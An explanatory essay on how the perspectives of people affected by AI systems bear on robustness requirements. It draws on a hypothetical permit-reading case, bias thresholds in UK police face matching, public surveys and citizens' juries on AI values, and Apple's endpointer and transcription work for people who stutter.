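# How affected people's perspectives shape robustness requirements for AI systems

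## What a robustness requirement is and who is affected by it

Robustness, in artificial intelligence (AI), is a system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change. Software that reads X-rays well in the hospital where it was developed may read them badly in another hospital with an older scanner and different patients. A robustness requirement is a written statement of what behaviour a given system must maintain, under which conditions, and to what standard. Developers usually write it, sometimes with a buyer or a regulator. Many of the people affected by failures, such as a patient whose scan the software misreads or a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car, have no part in writing it. They may worry about conditions that the developers never considered and mind some errors far more than others.

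Researchers have been slow to agree on what "robustness" means. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, point out that three of the most influential machine-learning textbooks have no index entry for it. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in their survey *A.I. Robustness*, call the notion ill-defined. The general definition they found in the literature is quite narrow, requiring that a model's performance not suffer when its parameters, the internal numbers set during training, are slightly off. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) come closer to ordinary use in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, a study of what auditors of AI systems need. They define a robust system as one that maintains "specified acceptable behaviour" when relevant inputs or conditions change, which means that a person has to specify what counts as acceptable.

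Freiesleben and Grote give the most exact account of robustness. They argue that it relates a target, a modifier, a domain and a tolerance. The target is what should stay stable (say, the accuracy of the X-ray software), and the modifier is what changes (the scanner). The domain is the range of changes under consideration (which scanners), and the tolerance is how far the target may move. Formally, a target T is robust to a modifier M if, for every value m in the domain, setting M to m changes T by no more than the tolerance.

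The words "for every" matter to people in unusual circumstances. If the system fails on one scanner inside the domain, the claim is false, however few patients that scanner serves, but failures on scanners outside the domain don't count. It therefore matters a great deal who chooses the domain. Freiesleben and Grote leave that choice to whoever applies the concept, because the right domain depends on the context.

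Their account also has a gap, because it measures stability from wherever the system started. Software that misreads one group of patients from the first day, and keeps doing so at the same rate, counts as perfectly robust. Freiesleben and Grote do say that a robustness analysis only makes sense once a model performs well under training conditions, but a model can perform well overall and badly for a small group. Defining robustness in terms of acceptable behaviour closes the gap, provided that someone asks who finds the behaviour acceptable.

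### What can change

Natural robustness is robustness to changes that arise in ordinary use, such as blur, noise or poor light. Freiesleben and Grote cite a field study in Thailand of a model that had matched certified ophthalmologists at grading diabetic eye disease during development. In clinics, it could not grade many of the photographs because staff had taken them in poor light.

Adversarial robustness is robustness to inputs designed to make the system fail. Hornischer (2026) opens *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* with a well-known example, in which a small sticker on a stop sign causes image-recognition software to classify the sign as a speed limit sign.

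Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. Hornischer gives the example of a model trained on patients from a few hospitals and then used in many. Time alone can produce a shift. A model trained in 2020 to detect COVID-19 from a dry cough and a lost sense of smell would have been out of date by the end of 2022, when newer variants produced those symptoms less often. Using the system can also produce a shift. For example, a lender's model starts out fair, but better-off applicants learn what it rewards, and a few months later it assigns marginalised applicants higher interest rates. Some natural changes are also distribution shifts, such as poor light for a model trained only on well-lit photographs.

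Newer models still have these weaknesses. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a set of tests for models that handle images and text together, covers blur, noise and weather effects. Its main finding is that the models are highly sensitive to spatial changes and to resampling, which happens when a picture is resized. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) similarly warns that models that do well on everyday photographs may do much worse on medical images, screenshots or pictures taken from odd angles.

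Hornischer proved that engineers cannot avoid arguments about conditions by demanding a safety margin around every input. For example, suppose that whenever software for sorting images of handwritten digits reads an image as a 2, it must also read every image within some fixed distance as a 2. If that 2 is gradually changed into a 3 in steps smaller than that distance, the software must read the image as a 2 at every step, even when it has become a 3. The only behaviours that satisfy the demand are those the software shows on every image or on none, so it cannot tell digits apart.

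This simple version of the proof assumes that a series of small changes can turn any realistic image into any other, with every image in between also realistic. Hornischer's main theorem drops that assumption and relies on four general principles about robust and trustworthy behaviour. The result does not cover some weaker notions of robustness, such as a margin whose width varies from input to input. But these allow the margin to be very thin for some inputs, and somebody has to decide how thin it may get and for which inputs.

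### The four parts of a requirement

According to Owotogbe and colleagues, anyone who assesses robustness must first specify what they are assessing, the behaviour they expect, the condition under which they expect it, and the acceptance criterion, which is the measured level at which a test result counts as good enough. Their example is an image classifier that must keep a stated minimum accuracy when the test images carry random noise of a stated strength. All four are choices, and the people affected by a system might make them differently.

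Suppose a city buys software to read handwritten applications for parking permits. The contract requires the recognition model to transcribe at least 97% of scanned forms in blue or black ink without errors.

This contract treats the recognition model as the system, which is natural for the developers because they control little else. But an applicant also deals with the database that stores the misread address, the automatic refusal letter, and the counter where a clerk may or may not be able to correct the error. Owotogbe and colleagues allow a claim to concern either a single model or the whole system around it. A model with a 2% error rate and an attentive clerk to correct its mistakes may serve applicants better than a model with a 1% error rate and no clerk.

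The requirement is that the software keep transcribing correctly. Applicants might prefer that it stop guessing when the writing is hard to read and pass the form to a person, which engineers call a reject option. City staff would spend time on these forms, but the applicant would wait an extra day or two instead of getting a wrong permit and perhaps a fine. The contract also counts all errors equally, although a wrong middle initial is a nuisance and a wrong number plate can get a car towed.

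The contract names ink colour as a condition that may vary. Developers tend to list changes they can generate and measure, such as ink colour or image noise. Applicants would mention others, such as pencil, a form filled in on someone's knee in a waiting room, or a hand that shakes. As Owotogbe and colleagues stress, results under one condition do not transfer to the others, so a test with faded ink does not show how well the system reads shaky handwriting.

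Under the contract's acceptance criterion, the software may misread up to 3% of all forms. Suppose 100,000 people each submit one form, and 1% of them have a hand tremor. The software misreads 40% of the forms from people with a tremor and 2% of the rest. That makes 400 errors in the first group and 1,980 in the second, or about 2.4% of all forms, so the software passes. The contract sets no limit on errors for people with a tremor, because the software would pass even if it misread all 1,000 of their forms. The total would then be 2,980 errors, still just under 3%.

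A separate limit for each group would fix this, and Owotogbe and colleagues ask auditors to compare robustness across the groups that matter to a claim. But the city has to know beforehand that it should count people with a tremor as a group, and it has to test enough of their forms. A random batch of 1,000 forms would contain about ten of theirs. At a true error rate of 40%, a tester would expect four errors in those ten but could easily see two or six, so the result would be too imprecise for holding a supplier to the limit.

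### Every threshold ranks the errors

How much deviation a system should be allowed depends on how much harm its errors do. Freiesleben and Grote contrast software that supports clinical decisions, where little deviation is tolerable, with software that catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers, where much more is. Most people would agree about that pair, but agreement is harder when false alarms harm one party and misses harm another, because any setting that reduces one kind of error tends to increase the other. Whoever picks the setting has judged, knowingly or not, which error is worse. A formula can calculate a threshold, but only after someone has decided how bad each error is. Legislation may also leave this judgment open. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of robustness.

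British police forces made such a judgement, and it later became public. They use face-matching software to search the Police National Database, and the software returns a possible match only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. This threshold is a setting inside the system, whereas an acceptance criterion applies to test results, but the same reasoning holds for both. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold to reduce bias, then reversed the order the following month after forces complained of fewer "investigative leads". At the higher threshold, the share of searches with a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

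That fall may have been a large loss to policing, but we can't tell from the two percentages, because they don't separate potential matches with the right person from those with the wrong one.

The harms of a lower setting are easier to see. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reported test results from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. At one of the lower settings, the software wrongly produced a match in 0.04% of searches for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects, 5.5% for Black subjects and 9.9% for Black women. Police forces that wanted more leads would therefore get them by exposing Black and Asian people, who had no say in the setting, to far more false matches than white people. The data protection regulator had no say either. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition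 technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner complained that nobody had told the office about the bias until the week before, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. In November 2026 the government announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

### Users, affected people and other stakeholders

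In the police case, the users are officers. The people whom the software misidentifies never use it, and most will never know that it compared their faces with anyone's. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how police, based on a face-recognition result, arrested a Tennessee grandmother for bank fraud in North Dakota, where she had never been. She spent nearly six months in jail, could not pay her bills, and lost her home.

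Affected people are those who bear the consequences of a system's behaviour, whether or not they use it or chose it. Stakeholder is a wider term for anyone with an interest in the system, including the company that sells it and the regulator that checks it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the difference with software that helps doctors write clinical notes. The doctor uses the software, but if it garbles a dosage, the patient takes the wrong dose. Families, insurers and hospital administrators also have stakes, some more direct than others. Since such a list could be extended indefinitely, the paper advises finding the most consequential of these people early and keeping them involved throughout the design.

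Sorting people this way helps when deciding whom to consult. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) distinguishes developers and deployers, oversight bodies, users, and affected communities. A company can easily hear from only the first three and believe it has consulted everyone. Users can file complaints, switch products or work around a fault. A survey of police officers about face-matching software would have collected many opinions on missed leads without including the grandmother's view.

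### Three meanings of "human-centred"

Researchers who call their work on robustness human-centred may have quite different things in mind.

Some robustness requirements use human judgement as the standard for acceptable performance. In adversarial robustness, the standard attack is a change to the input that people cannot perceive, so software should still recognise a stop sign if a person would. Engineers have also written formal requirements for image recognition software to withstand any change that leaves human viewers' judgement intact. This approach gives a clear standard without asking people what they want, but its weakness is the choice of which people to use as the standard. Tocchetti and colleagues note that researchers who generate adversarial texts impose rules to keep them realistic to human readers, but have seldom run studies to check whether readers find them realistic.

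Others, including Tocchetti and colleagues, use the term to mean treating people as a source of knowledge for engineers. Tocchetti and colleagues searched four databases for work published between January 2012 and July 2022, and narrowed about 100,000 results to 560 papers for analysis, of which they summarised 380. Computer vision dominated, with far fewer papers on language. Most researchers studied artificial attacks and the defences against them, and few tried to define the natural disturbances that a system meets in use. Many methods depended on human knowledge, for example to decide which disturbances are plausible, but their inventors rarely examined how people perform that task or what makes it hard. Tocchetti and colleagues found no study of how practitioners, the people who build these systems for a living, deal with robustness in their work. The closest was an interview study about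 running models after release.

They proposed remedies, including shared records of the disturbances typical of each field and a bank of the questions practitioners ask about robustness. The people considered throughout are engineers, domain experts or paid annotators, and those who suffer the failures are hardly mentioned.

The survey may have missed research on disturbances from ordinary life. Its search terms included "human knowledge" and "human-in-the-loop" but nothing about participation, stakeholders or affected communities, and the team excluded papers that called for specialist knowledge of a field, such as healthcare. Research with patients could have been excluded at either point. The survey does establish that a large body of technical work on robustness, even when read by people looking for the human element, contained little about these disturbances, which affected people are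 best placed to describe.

The last sense of "human-centred" concerns the people who bear a system's failures. It involves asking them which failures matter and what would be tolerable, and their answers may change any of the four parts of a requirement. A project can be human-centred in the other two senses without its team ever speaking to anyone the product has harmed. *Which Humans?* (2025), a Computing Research Association paper for American policymakers, uses this last sense. It warns technologists against setting priorities from the perspective of a small group of developers, and calls for communities to contribute local knowledge at every stage from first idea to deployment.

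### Why listen

People offer three reasons for bringing affected people into the writing of requirements, and they do not stand or fall together.

One reason to consult affected people is that they know how systems fail in use. Owotogbe and colleagues argue that an audit which relies only on technical developers may miss failures that others would recognise. In the invented case, the city missed the shaky handwriting in this way. This is a factual claim, which one can test by checking whether consultation turns up failures that the developers had not already found in their logs. The reason is somewhat weaker where the logs are good.

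Affected people bear the harm from a system's errors. A developer who sets a tolerance for other people's losses has less reason to be careful than someone who will bear those losses. Owotogbe and colleagues therefore want auditors to give more weight to people whom a failure would affect more directly. However, being at risk doesn't give people technical insight, and those at risk may disagree with each other. The victim of an unsolved burglary and a man whom the software wrongly matches to it are both harmed by the same system's errors, but they would want the match threshold moved in opposite directions.

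The last reason is that people have a claim to a say in what others do to them. *Which Humans?* leans this way when it recommends that funders look for community leadership in research proposals as well as community engagement. If the claim is sound, it holds even when consultation does not change the error rate, so measuring the system's performance cannot refute it. This reason also requires more than the other two, because an engineer can learn from people or protect them from losses without giving them any power over the decision.

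Practitioners seem to accept all this in principle, but less strongly than they accept other requirements. Owotogbe and colleagues asked 128 of them to rate 43 proposed requirements for robustness audits, in 16 categories. The engagement category, which covers independent auditors as well as affected people, had the lowest agreement, at 76% of ratings, compared with 86% for fitting audits into existing workflows. The lowest-rated requirement, at 72%, was to prioritize stakeholders according to their exposure and knowledge. One respondent supported involving stakeholders but wanted the conclusions to remain based on evidence.

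These are still clear majorities, and 57% of the respondents were under 25, while most had three years' experience or less in robustness work. Some of the gaps are also tiny. For example, 81% agreed with involving experts early and 77% with including diverse perspectives, among them those of affected people, a difference of six respondents. The wording of the two items is more informative than the scores. Owotogbe and colleagues want early involvement because that is when the audit's scope, tests and acceptance criteria take shape, and they name domain and technical experts for that stage.

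## What people say matters when they are asked to rank AI qualities

Much of the evidence on public priorities comes from asking people to compare words such as safety, fairness and privacy. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) put the same questions to 743 people chosen to match the US census, 755 crowdworkers (who do small paid tasks online, such as labelling training data) and 175 AI practitioners. After removing inattentive respondents, they had 516, 607 and 140 left.

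Each respondent picked the five most important values from a list of 12. They then rated some of the values for systems that predicted disease or loan repayment, targeted advertisements, or recommended films. Finally, they said which of two values developers should put first when the two conflict.

The public chose safety most often, with 76% putting it among their five values, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. The crowdworkers largely agreed. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. When two values conflicted, all three groups put safety above transparency, and most respondents put privacy above performance. The public split almost evenly between fairness and performance. Across the groups, respondents favoured performance for disease prediction and film recommendations, but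 fairness for loans and advertisements.

Three of the 12 values include robustness in the definitions that respondents saw. A safe system "performs reliably and safely", a high-performing one "consistently produces good predictions", and a fair one "works equally well for everyone". Someone who wants permit software to cope with shaky handwriting could reasonably have ticked any of the three. The definitions therefore don't support the conclusion that the public wants reliable systems and engineers want fair ones.

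Politics also explains part of the gap between practitioners and the public. Liberal respondents chose fairness more often, and 52% of the practitioners leaned liberal, against 26% of the public. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this accounts for about 27% of the difference between the two groups' views of fairness. They recruited most of the practitioners through an open call on Twitter, so the sample may not resemble the profession. Surprisingly, people who had experienced discrimination were no more likely than others to put fairness above performance. *From Values to Frameworks*, a later study of practitioners, criticises the survey for recording priorities without the reasoning behind them, a limitation Jakesch and colleagues had listed.

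### Accuracy or an explanation

Many of the most accurate AI models are too complex for anyone to say why they reached a particular decision. For the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), researchers told 3,513 UK residents that an explanation may not always be possible and asked how they would weigh explanations against accuracy. Only 8% thought accuracy was more important, while 62% wanted an explanation every time, including 37% who wanted humans to make the decisions. The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), which surveyed more than 4,000 adults in Britain, found much the same.

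Two citizens' juries came to nearly the opposite view about medicine. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste et al., 2021) describes the juries, which met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members, who spent five days hearing evidence and deliberating before they voted. The organisers chose them from 451 applicants to match the census and the spread of opinion about automation in a national poll. Jurors questioned expert witnesses, some of whom argued for one side, and an independent panel checked the materials for bias.

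The jurors considered four decisions, and for each they chose between three systems. The numbers below are votes out of 36.

| Decision | Less accurate than human experts, full explanation | As accurate as experts, partial explanation | More accurate than experts, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching a donor kidney to a patient | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
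| Assessing an offender | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the stroke and kidney transplant cases, jurors reasoned that a correct decision could save a life, which mattered more than the patient's need for an explanation. One group compared a transplant offer to a lottery win, where nobody needs to know the order in which the balls came up. In the recruitment case, jurors doubted that there was a single best candidate for software to find, and thought a rejected applicant could use an explanation to do better next time. In the criminal justice case, some doubted that software could judge a person's potential to reoffend at all, and one juror thought accuracy mattered less because the data were so subjective. Jurors who distrusted the accuracy figure saw explanations partly as a way to catch errors not reflected in that figure.

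The contrast between the medical cases and the others may be weaker than it appears from the votes. Witnesses on the medical cases included a kidney patient and a support worker from a stroke charity. On the other two cases, jurors heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, but not from a rejected applicant or a suspect. The juries also disagreed about recruitment. Manchester's jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose the middle one. The results still informed official British guidance on explaining AI decisions, under which organisations should consider the context.

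The survey and the juries may have differed so much because the survey question named no particular use and gave no accuracy levels, whereas jurors had a specific patient in mind, three defined systems and days to think. The evidence can't separate these causes. Forcing a choice does seem to matter. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) found that people value understandable decisions but favour accuracy when they must give up one for the other. But patients don't always put accuracy first. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, a review, cites a dermatology survey in which explainability carried 26.6% of the weight in patients' preferences and diagnostic accuracy 20.6%.

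People's preferences do not always change with the setting. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026) compared preferences on trade-offs across decisions about insurance, jobs, mortgages and prison. They differed significantly between settings for only two of the trade-offs, both between fairness and the protection of the data used to train the system.

### Newer evidence on errors and failure

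More recent surveys confirm that people worry about errors, even when they aren't given a list of values. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer held open-ended conversations with users of the company's chatbot, Claude, in December 2025. According to EMSNow's *What Do 81,000 AI Users Actually Worry About?*, 26.7% named unreliability and hallucinations, which are false statements that a chatbot presents as fact, and 22.3% named jobs and the economy. Because these people already use a chatbot, their answers are weak evidence of what concerns people whom other AI systems judge or watch. Nesta, an innovation charity, found that accuracy problems were the British public's most common concern at 45%, but privacy was close behind at 43%.

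The failures people worry about depend on the system. In the Ada Lovelace Institute survey, 69% worried that driverless cars would be unreliable. The most common worry about robotic care assistants was the loss of human contact, at 82%, and the most common worry about cancer detection software was that doctors would rely on it too heavily, at 64%.

Choice experiments come closer than direct rankings to the decisions that engineers face. Respondents choose between two imaginary systems that differ in several features at once. After many such choices, analysts can estimate how much each feature affects the decision. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026) explains that a direct ranking is simpler to answer, but a choice makes people trade one feature for another.

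Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 US adults to imagine that an AI system was diagnosing their rash. Respondents were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a system that was better than a specialist than one that was worse than a general practitioner. A clinician's presence raised that likelihood by 18.4 points, training on data representative of the US population by 11.9, and Food and Drug Administration approval by 11.1.

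*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 choice experiments on AI in health care. Effectiveness mattered most to people in 17 of 30 applications. Responsibility mattered most in a Danish and a Singaporean experiment, and ease of use often mattered most for tools that support decisions.

Privacy ranked much lower than in the 2022 survey. It came last in eight of the applications, although four of those come from a single Australian study. The most likely reason is that privacy was defined more narrowly. In one breast-screening experiment, for example, it meant whether the service could use a woman's data for research and service improvement as well as for her own care. Jakesch and colleagues had described a much broader promise of strong safeguards to their respondents.

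Outside medicine, the most useful experiment told people how often each system made errors. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) asked 1,919 US job seekers to choose between hiring systems in eight pairs. The systems wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. Cutting that rate from 30% to 10% made a system 28.5 percentage points more likely to be chosen. Including a human in the decision added almost as much, 27.2 points. A right to have a human review a rejection added 15.6 points, an explanation 12.8 and an independent bias audit 6.8.

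Applicants valued an appeal about the same at every error rate. If they wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, they should have valued them more when mistakes were common. Perhaps people see a hearing as a matter of respect. Wang and colleagues point out that applicants may also doubt that appeals work in a system that errs often, or take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is more accurate than its stated error rate suggests. Whatever the reason, a developer who cuts the error rate and removes the appeal has not given these applicants an equivalent system.

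Together, the newer studies support the earlier finding that people care a great deal about whether a system works. They give much less support to any fixed ranking of the values that come after that.

### From a ranking to a requirement

Public rankings help more with specifying the behaviour to be maintained than with the other parts of a robustness requirement. For example, the hiring experiment is a good reason to require that rejected applicants can reach a human reviewer, and the juries' votes are a reason not to sacrifice accuracy for explanations in stroke diagnosis.

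They help much less with the acceptance criterion. Wang and colleagues caution against treating their figures as exchange rates, for example by calculating from the hiring results that an appeal is worth about 11 percentage points of wrongful rejections and relaxing the error limit by that amount. They also tested no error rates below 10%, so the results can't show whether applicants would accept 5% or 1%.

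The weight people give a feature also depends on the range of values researchers show them. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, accuracy ranged from 60% to 100%, while the wait for a diagnosis ranged only from zero to 30 minutes. Accuracy was bound to look important next to a half-hour wait. If the wait had ranged up to six weeks, speed might have looked far more important, even to people with the same values. Results from simple polls also depend on which options are compared. TechRound reported Ada Lovelace Institute polling in which the public put fairness and safety ahead of economic gains and faster development, but this doesn't show how they would rank fairness against safety.

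The rankings provide little evidence about how well people expect a system to perform under different conditions. Neither the juries nor the rash and hiring experiments covered how much worse a system could acceptably perform on an older scanner or with an unfamiliar accent. The closest evidence comes from the rash experiment, and it is not encouraging. Respondents were no less likely to choose a system trained on disproportionately white, male and wealthy patients than one that came with no information about its training. They also valued certification by the local hospital less than federal approval, though the local check is the one that can show whether the system works on that hospital's patients. Bracic and colleagues note that patients rarely receive such information.

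Respondents can hardly be blamed for this, since most had probably never encountered the failure in question and many had never heard of the system. Only 18% of the Ada Lovelace Institute sample knew that AI could help assess eligibility for welfare benefits, compared with 93% who had heard of driverless cars. Explaining the system first may help, but it can also change people's answers. *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, an Australian choice experiment, acknowledges that its briefing may have changed women's preferences, because few knew how screening already worked.

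Some respondents may also reject the premise that AI should be used. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports that 41% of more than 2,000 UK adults surveyed thought AI was dangerous and wanted it kept out of the public sector. Asking them which quality matters most in a benefits algorithm misses their objection to using one.

### Whom a representative sample reaches

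Defenders of surveys can fairly answer much of this criticism by pointing out that small workshops include only people who can attend. Jurors in Manchester and Coventry needed five free days, and nearly all were recruited through a job website. The Ada Lovelace Institute drew its survey sample from a randomly recruited panel and included extra people from groups that surveys often miss. It reached 1,319 people on low incomes and 962 with few digital skills, and interviewers telephoned 222 people who did not use the internet or preferred to talk.

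A survey of this size can reveal disagreements that a group of 18 people could not. Of the public as a whole, 91% called facial recognition for policing beneficial and 39% were concerned about it. Concern rose to 57% among Black respondents and 52% among Asian respondents. A police force that consulted only the national average would miss this greater concern among the groups that the police software described earlier was more likely to match wrongly.

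But even this survey reached only 198 Black respondents, because the whole panel had just 353 Black members. It also had to treat people of Bangladeshi, Pakistani and Chinese heritage as one Asian group. Smaller groups barely appear in such surveys, which is why researchers have surveyed people who stutter and blind people separately.

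## Speech recognition and people who stutter

About 1% of people stutter, so a representative survey of 3,500 adults would include only about 35 people who do. A person who stutters may repeat a sound or word ("p-p-pop"), stretch a sound ("mmmmmom"), or block, meaning they briefly can't get the next sound out. A block may be silent or produce a gasp. Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa often fail with stuttered speech, and Apple's attempt to fix this is an unusually detailed example of how engineers can turn a complaint into a measurable target.

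### How an assistant detects the end of a command

*From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (Lea, Huang and colleagues, 2023), a study for Apple, describes how voice assistants usually work. A user says a wake word, such as "Hey Siri", and then a command. While the user speaks, a recogniser turns the sound into text and an endpointer estimates whether the command is complete. Once the endpointer signals that it is, the assistant stops listening, and another model uses the text to identify the user's request. Dictation software usually has no endpointer, because the user presses a button to start and stop.

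For each short slice of sound, Apple's endpointer calculates how likely the command is to be complete. It uses the length of the silence and the chance that the latest word is the last one. When the likelihood exceeds a threshold, the system stops listening. A higher threshold means fewer interruptions but a longer wait after every command.

Apple trained this model on completed commands from the general population, in which a long silence usually means the speaker has finished. Someone who blocks may say "Set a timer for", fall silent for two seconds, and then say "ten minutes". Until speech resumes, the silence sounds like the one at the end of a command. The words should show that the command is unfinished, since few commands end in "for". But a block can also come after words that could be a complete command, such as "Play some jazz" when the speaker means to add "from the sixties".

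In the *TurnBench* (2026) tests of turn-taking in spoken dialogue, endpointers that rely on sound alone raised too many false alarms, while those that also use language stayed within the permitted rate.

### What people told Apple

In mid-2022, Lea and colleagues surveyed 61 people in the United States who stutter. A speech-language pathologist rated the stutter as mild in 12 of them, moderate in 31 and severe in 18. Twenty-five said voice assistants cut them off often or always. Of the 59 who had used an assistant, 36 gave being cut off as a reason for not using assistants more, and 34 said assistants did not understand their speech well enough. When asked why the cut-offs happened, 44 of 57 blamed a pause or block.

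Some answers contained information that could not be found in any usage log. One respondent said the cut-offs create "a sense of having to rush which makes my speech worse", so one interruption may bring on the next. Twenty-seven people had used a device with a button to hold down while speaking, which can switch off the endpointer, and all of them found it useful. Others avoided assistants for reasons that better software would not remove. Twenty-two did not want other people to hear them talking to a device, and 13 found speaking took too much physical effort.

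The paper presents the engineering work as a response to the survey, but Apple had already collected the recordings for that work in 2020 and 2021. The company must already have suspected a problem, so the study is weak evidence that consultation uncovers failures developers don't know about. The survey added a measure of how common the cut-offs were and how much they mattered compared with other complaints.

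### Three thresholds

The recordings came from 91 people who stutter, 53 of whom also took the survey. Each speaker recorded 121 commands, and most added ten dictated messages. They chose their own words when prompted, for example, to find the lyrics of a favourite song. Lea and colleagues used the first 50 speakers to adjust the software and the other 41, all with a moderate or severe stutter, to test it.

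Apple had set the standard threshold so that the endpointer cut off 3% of commands from the general population. It cut off 23.8% of commands from the 41 test speakers, and more than half of the commands from seven of them. Lea and colleagues then calculated three higher thresholds that would have brought the average down to 3% for speakers in the first group with a mild, a moderate and a severe stutter, respectively. The thresholds performed as follows on the test speakers.

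| Threshold | Commands cut off | Median delay after the speaker finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.8% | 0.45 seconds |
| Set on mild stutters | 4.9% | 1.67 seconds |
| Set on moderate stutters | 2.5% | 2.19 seconds |
| Set on severe stutters | 0.8% | 3.10 seconds |

The study's headline figure, 79.1% fewer cut-offs, comes from the lowest of the new thresholds, which still missed the 3% target. The middle threshold met the target, but users would typically wait more than two seconds after each command instead of about half a second.

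### Two changes to the transcripts

Engineers usually measure a recogniser by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, added and missing words in its output divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. In one of the paper's examples, a speaker who stutters on the first word says "Add apples to my grocery list", and the recogniser returns "had had balls to my grocery list". Three errors against six reference words give a rate of 50%.

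The recogniser's average error rate was 4.8% for speakers with a mild stutter, about the same as for people who do not stutter, but 13.6% for those with a moderate stutter and 49.2% for those with a severe one. Four in five errors among the 41 test speakers were extra words, often because the recogniser had transcribed a repeated syllable as a separate word.

Lea and colleagues first adjusted how the recogniser chooses between possible transcripts, giving more weight to word sequences that are common in commands and a larger penalty to extra words. This cut the average error rate for the test speakers from 25.4% to 12.4%. They then deleted fillers and repeated words from the finished text, unless the repetition was likely in ordinary English, as in "we had had many discussions". Together, the two changes brought the rate down to 9.9%.

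The first change may make rare words harder to recognise, and the second could remove the intended repetition in "I am so so happy". After the changes, 27 of the 41 test speakers had an error rate below 10%, up from 20. Some researchers suggest this rate as the minimum standard for a useful assistant, and 14 speakers still did not meet it.

All these gains come from recordings of people with a moderate or severe stutter who spoke English while alone in a quiet place. Lea and colleagues ran the recordings through the software afterwards, so nobody in the study used the improved assistant. They name a live trial as the next step. In such a trial, people might stutter less once the assistant stopped rushing them, or more with colleagues in the room.

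Cut-offs and transcription errors are two different problems. Speakers who blocked more had more cut-offs (a correlation of 0.64), whereas speakers who repeated parts of words more often had more transcription errors (0.85). Blocks had no clear relation to transcription errors. *Cripping AI* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, based on the work of AImpower, a non-profit that develops speech technology with people who stutter, and concludes that audits should look at differences among people who stutter.

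### The complaint as a requirement

Lea and colleagues did not write a formal requirement, but their study supplies all four parts of one.

| Part | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| System | The endpointer of a voice assistant | Apple's engineers |
| Behaviour | Listening continues until the speaker has finished the command | The complaint about cut-offs |
| Condition | The speaker has a moderate or severe stutter, including silent blocks | The survey and the labelled recordings |
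| Acceptance criterion | On average, the endpointer cuts off no more than 3% of commands | Apple's target for the general population |

People who stutter shaped the middle two rows of the table. The 3% figure came from Apple, and a good argument for it is that it gives people who stutter the same standard as everyone else. But the same rate of cut-offs may harm them more if being cut off makes their next attempt harder. The survey had no questions about how many cut-offs people would accept or how long they would wait, and Lea and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how users feel about this trade-off.

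An average also allows large differences between people. With the middle threshold, half of the test speakers lost fewer than 1% of their commands, but some lost considerably more than 3%. A limit for each speaker would be stricter than a limit on the group average.

The first row also matters because, if the system is the whole assistant, the button is another way to meet the requirement. At least on a phone, it prevents cut-offs without adding delay. It doesn't help someone who is across the room from a smart speaker, or who relies on voice control because they cannot press buttons.

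### Who waits

The table of thresholds allows a rough estimate of how much waiting each increase adds per cut-off prevented. If the median delay is typical, the first step up from the standard threshold adds 122 seconds per 100 commands and prevents about 19 cut-offs, or six to seven seconds for each. The second step adds about 22 seconds for each further cut-off it prevents, and the third about 54. Someone who would otherwise have to repeat the whole command, with more blocks on the second attempt, might gladly accept 22 seconds, but someone who never blocks would get no benefit from the added waiting.

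Lea and colleagues therefore suggest letting users choose from a small set of thresholds. This spares everyone else the delay, but it only helps those who find the setting, and it works poorly on a speaker that a family shares. A fixed choice would also be wrong some of the time, since 40 of the 61 survey respondents said their speech changes from day to day.

A longer wait would help more than just people who stutter. *Everything Counts* (2025), a study of how people talk with voice agents, cites earlier work in which short mid-sentence pauses by people with dementia often triggered a reply. Lea and colleagues expect that people with Parkinson's disease or aphasia, a language disorder that can make words slow to come, might also benefit.

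Developers have a strong reason to shorten the wait instead. People in conversation typically leave gaps of around 200 milliseconds between turns, and according to *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for evaluating voice agents, none of the agents it covers can match that. Its turn-taking score rewards agents for replying promptly as well as for not interrupting. The effect of such a score on people who stutter depends on whose recordings the test includes.

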